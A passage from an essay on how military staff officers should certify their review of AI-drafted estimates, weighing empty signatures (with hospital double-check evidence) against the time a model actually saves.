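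The certificate also separates the two officers' responsibilities. The captain answers for whether the listed checks took place and whether, as far as the captain knows, the list of unchecked items is complete. The captain cannot act for the commander in accepting the risk to the attack. If the commander goes ahead without the call, the last line records who made that choice. Investigators could later check the captain's entries against records of the model's use.

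### More forms and more empty signatures

*Lying to Ourselves* describes officers signing for training that never took place. Such officers could easily fill in this certificate without checking anything. Evidence from hospitals strengthens this objection. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, researchers watched nurses satisfy a two-signature rule with checks that were "performative at best." The nurses were short of staff and time, and some thought it pointless to keep checking a familiar dose. One said the dose "was right on Wednesday, it's still right today."

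A certificate for every machine draft would probably have the same result. The division should require one only when a wrong product could change the commander's decision, and should stop requiring another signature in exchange. Zhao and colleagues similarly recommend reserving double-checks for higher-risk situations and providing the staff to do them.

If the chief of staff sends back every certificate that lists an unchecked figure, captains will learn to leave the "not checked" line blank. A chief who accepts honest gaps and occasionally checks an entry against the truck company's report gives captains less reason to lie and is more likely to catch them if they do. Some officers will still copy yesterday's entries, and a form cannot prevent that.

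### Is there any speed left?

Careful review can use up all the time a model saves. The officer in *From the Green Notebook*, who only spot-checks the drafts, is done by 6:15 p.m. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real clinics, nearly every AI-drafted reply to patients needed editing. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt their burden had fallen. A headquarters should therefore time the work instead of asking officers whether the tool helps.

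In the earlier invented example, the captain took 40 minutes to write the estimate unaided. With a model and a shorter review, the captain spends five minutes framing the problem, one generating the draft, 12 checking the decisive statements, five reworking the sums and three filling in the certificate. That takes 26 minutes and saves 14, provided the brigade answers the phone. The tool's advocates might hope for a larger saving.

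Fort Polk is more encouraging, because the staff published its orders on time even though section chiefs checked the drafts. Speed also matters less for some products than for others. If the commander's briefing is at six, an estimate ready at four has no advantage over one ready at half past four.

The objection is strongest when a decision cannot wait 26 minutes. If the enemy breaks through and the commander must move a brigade immediately, the G-4 may have to send the machine's figure marked "not checked." The commander may be right to act on it. In such cases most of the checking has to happen beforehand, by testing the tool on similar problems and deciding which of its answers officers may use without review.
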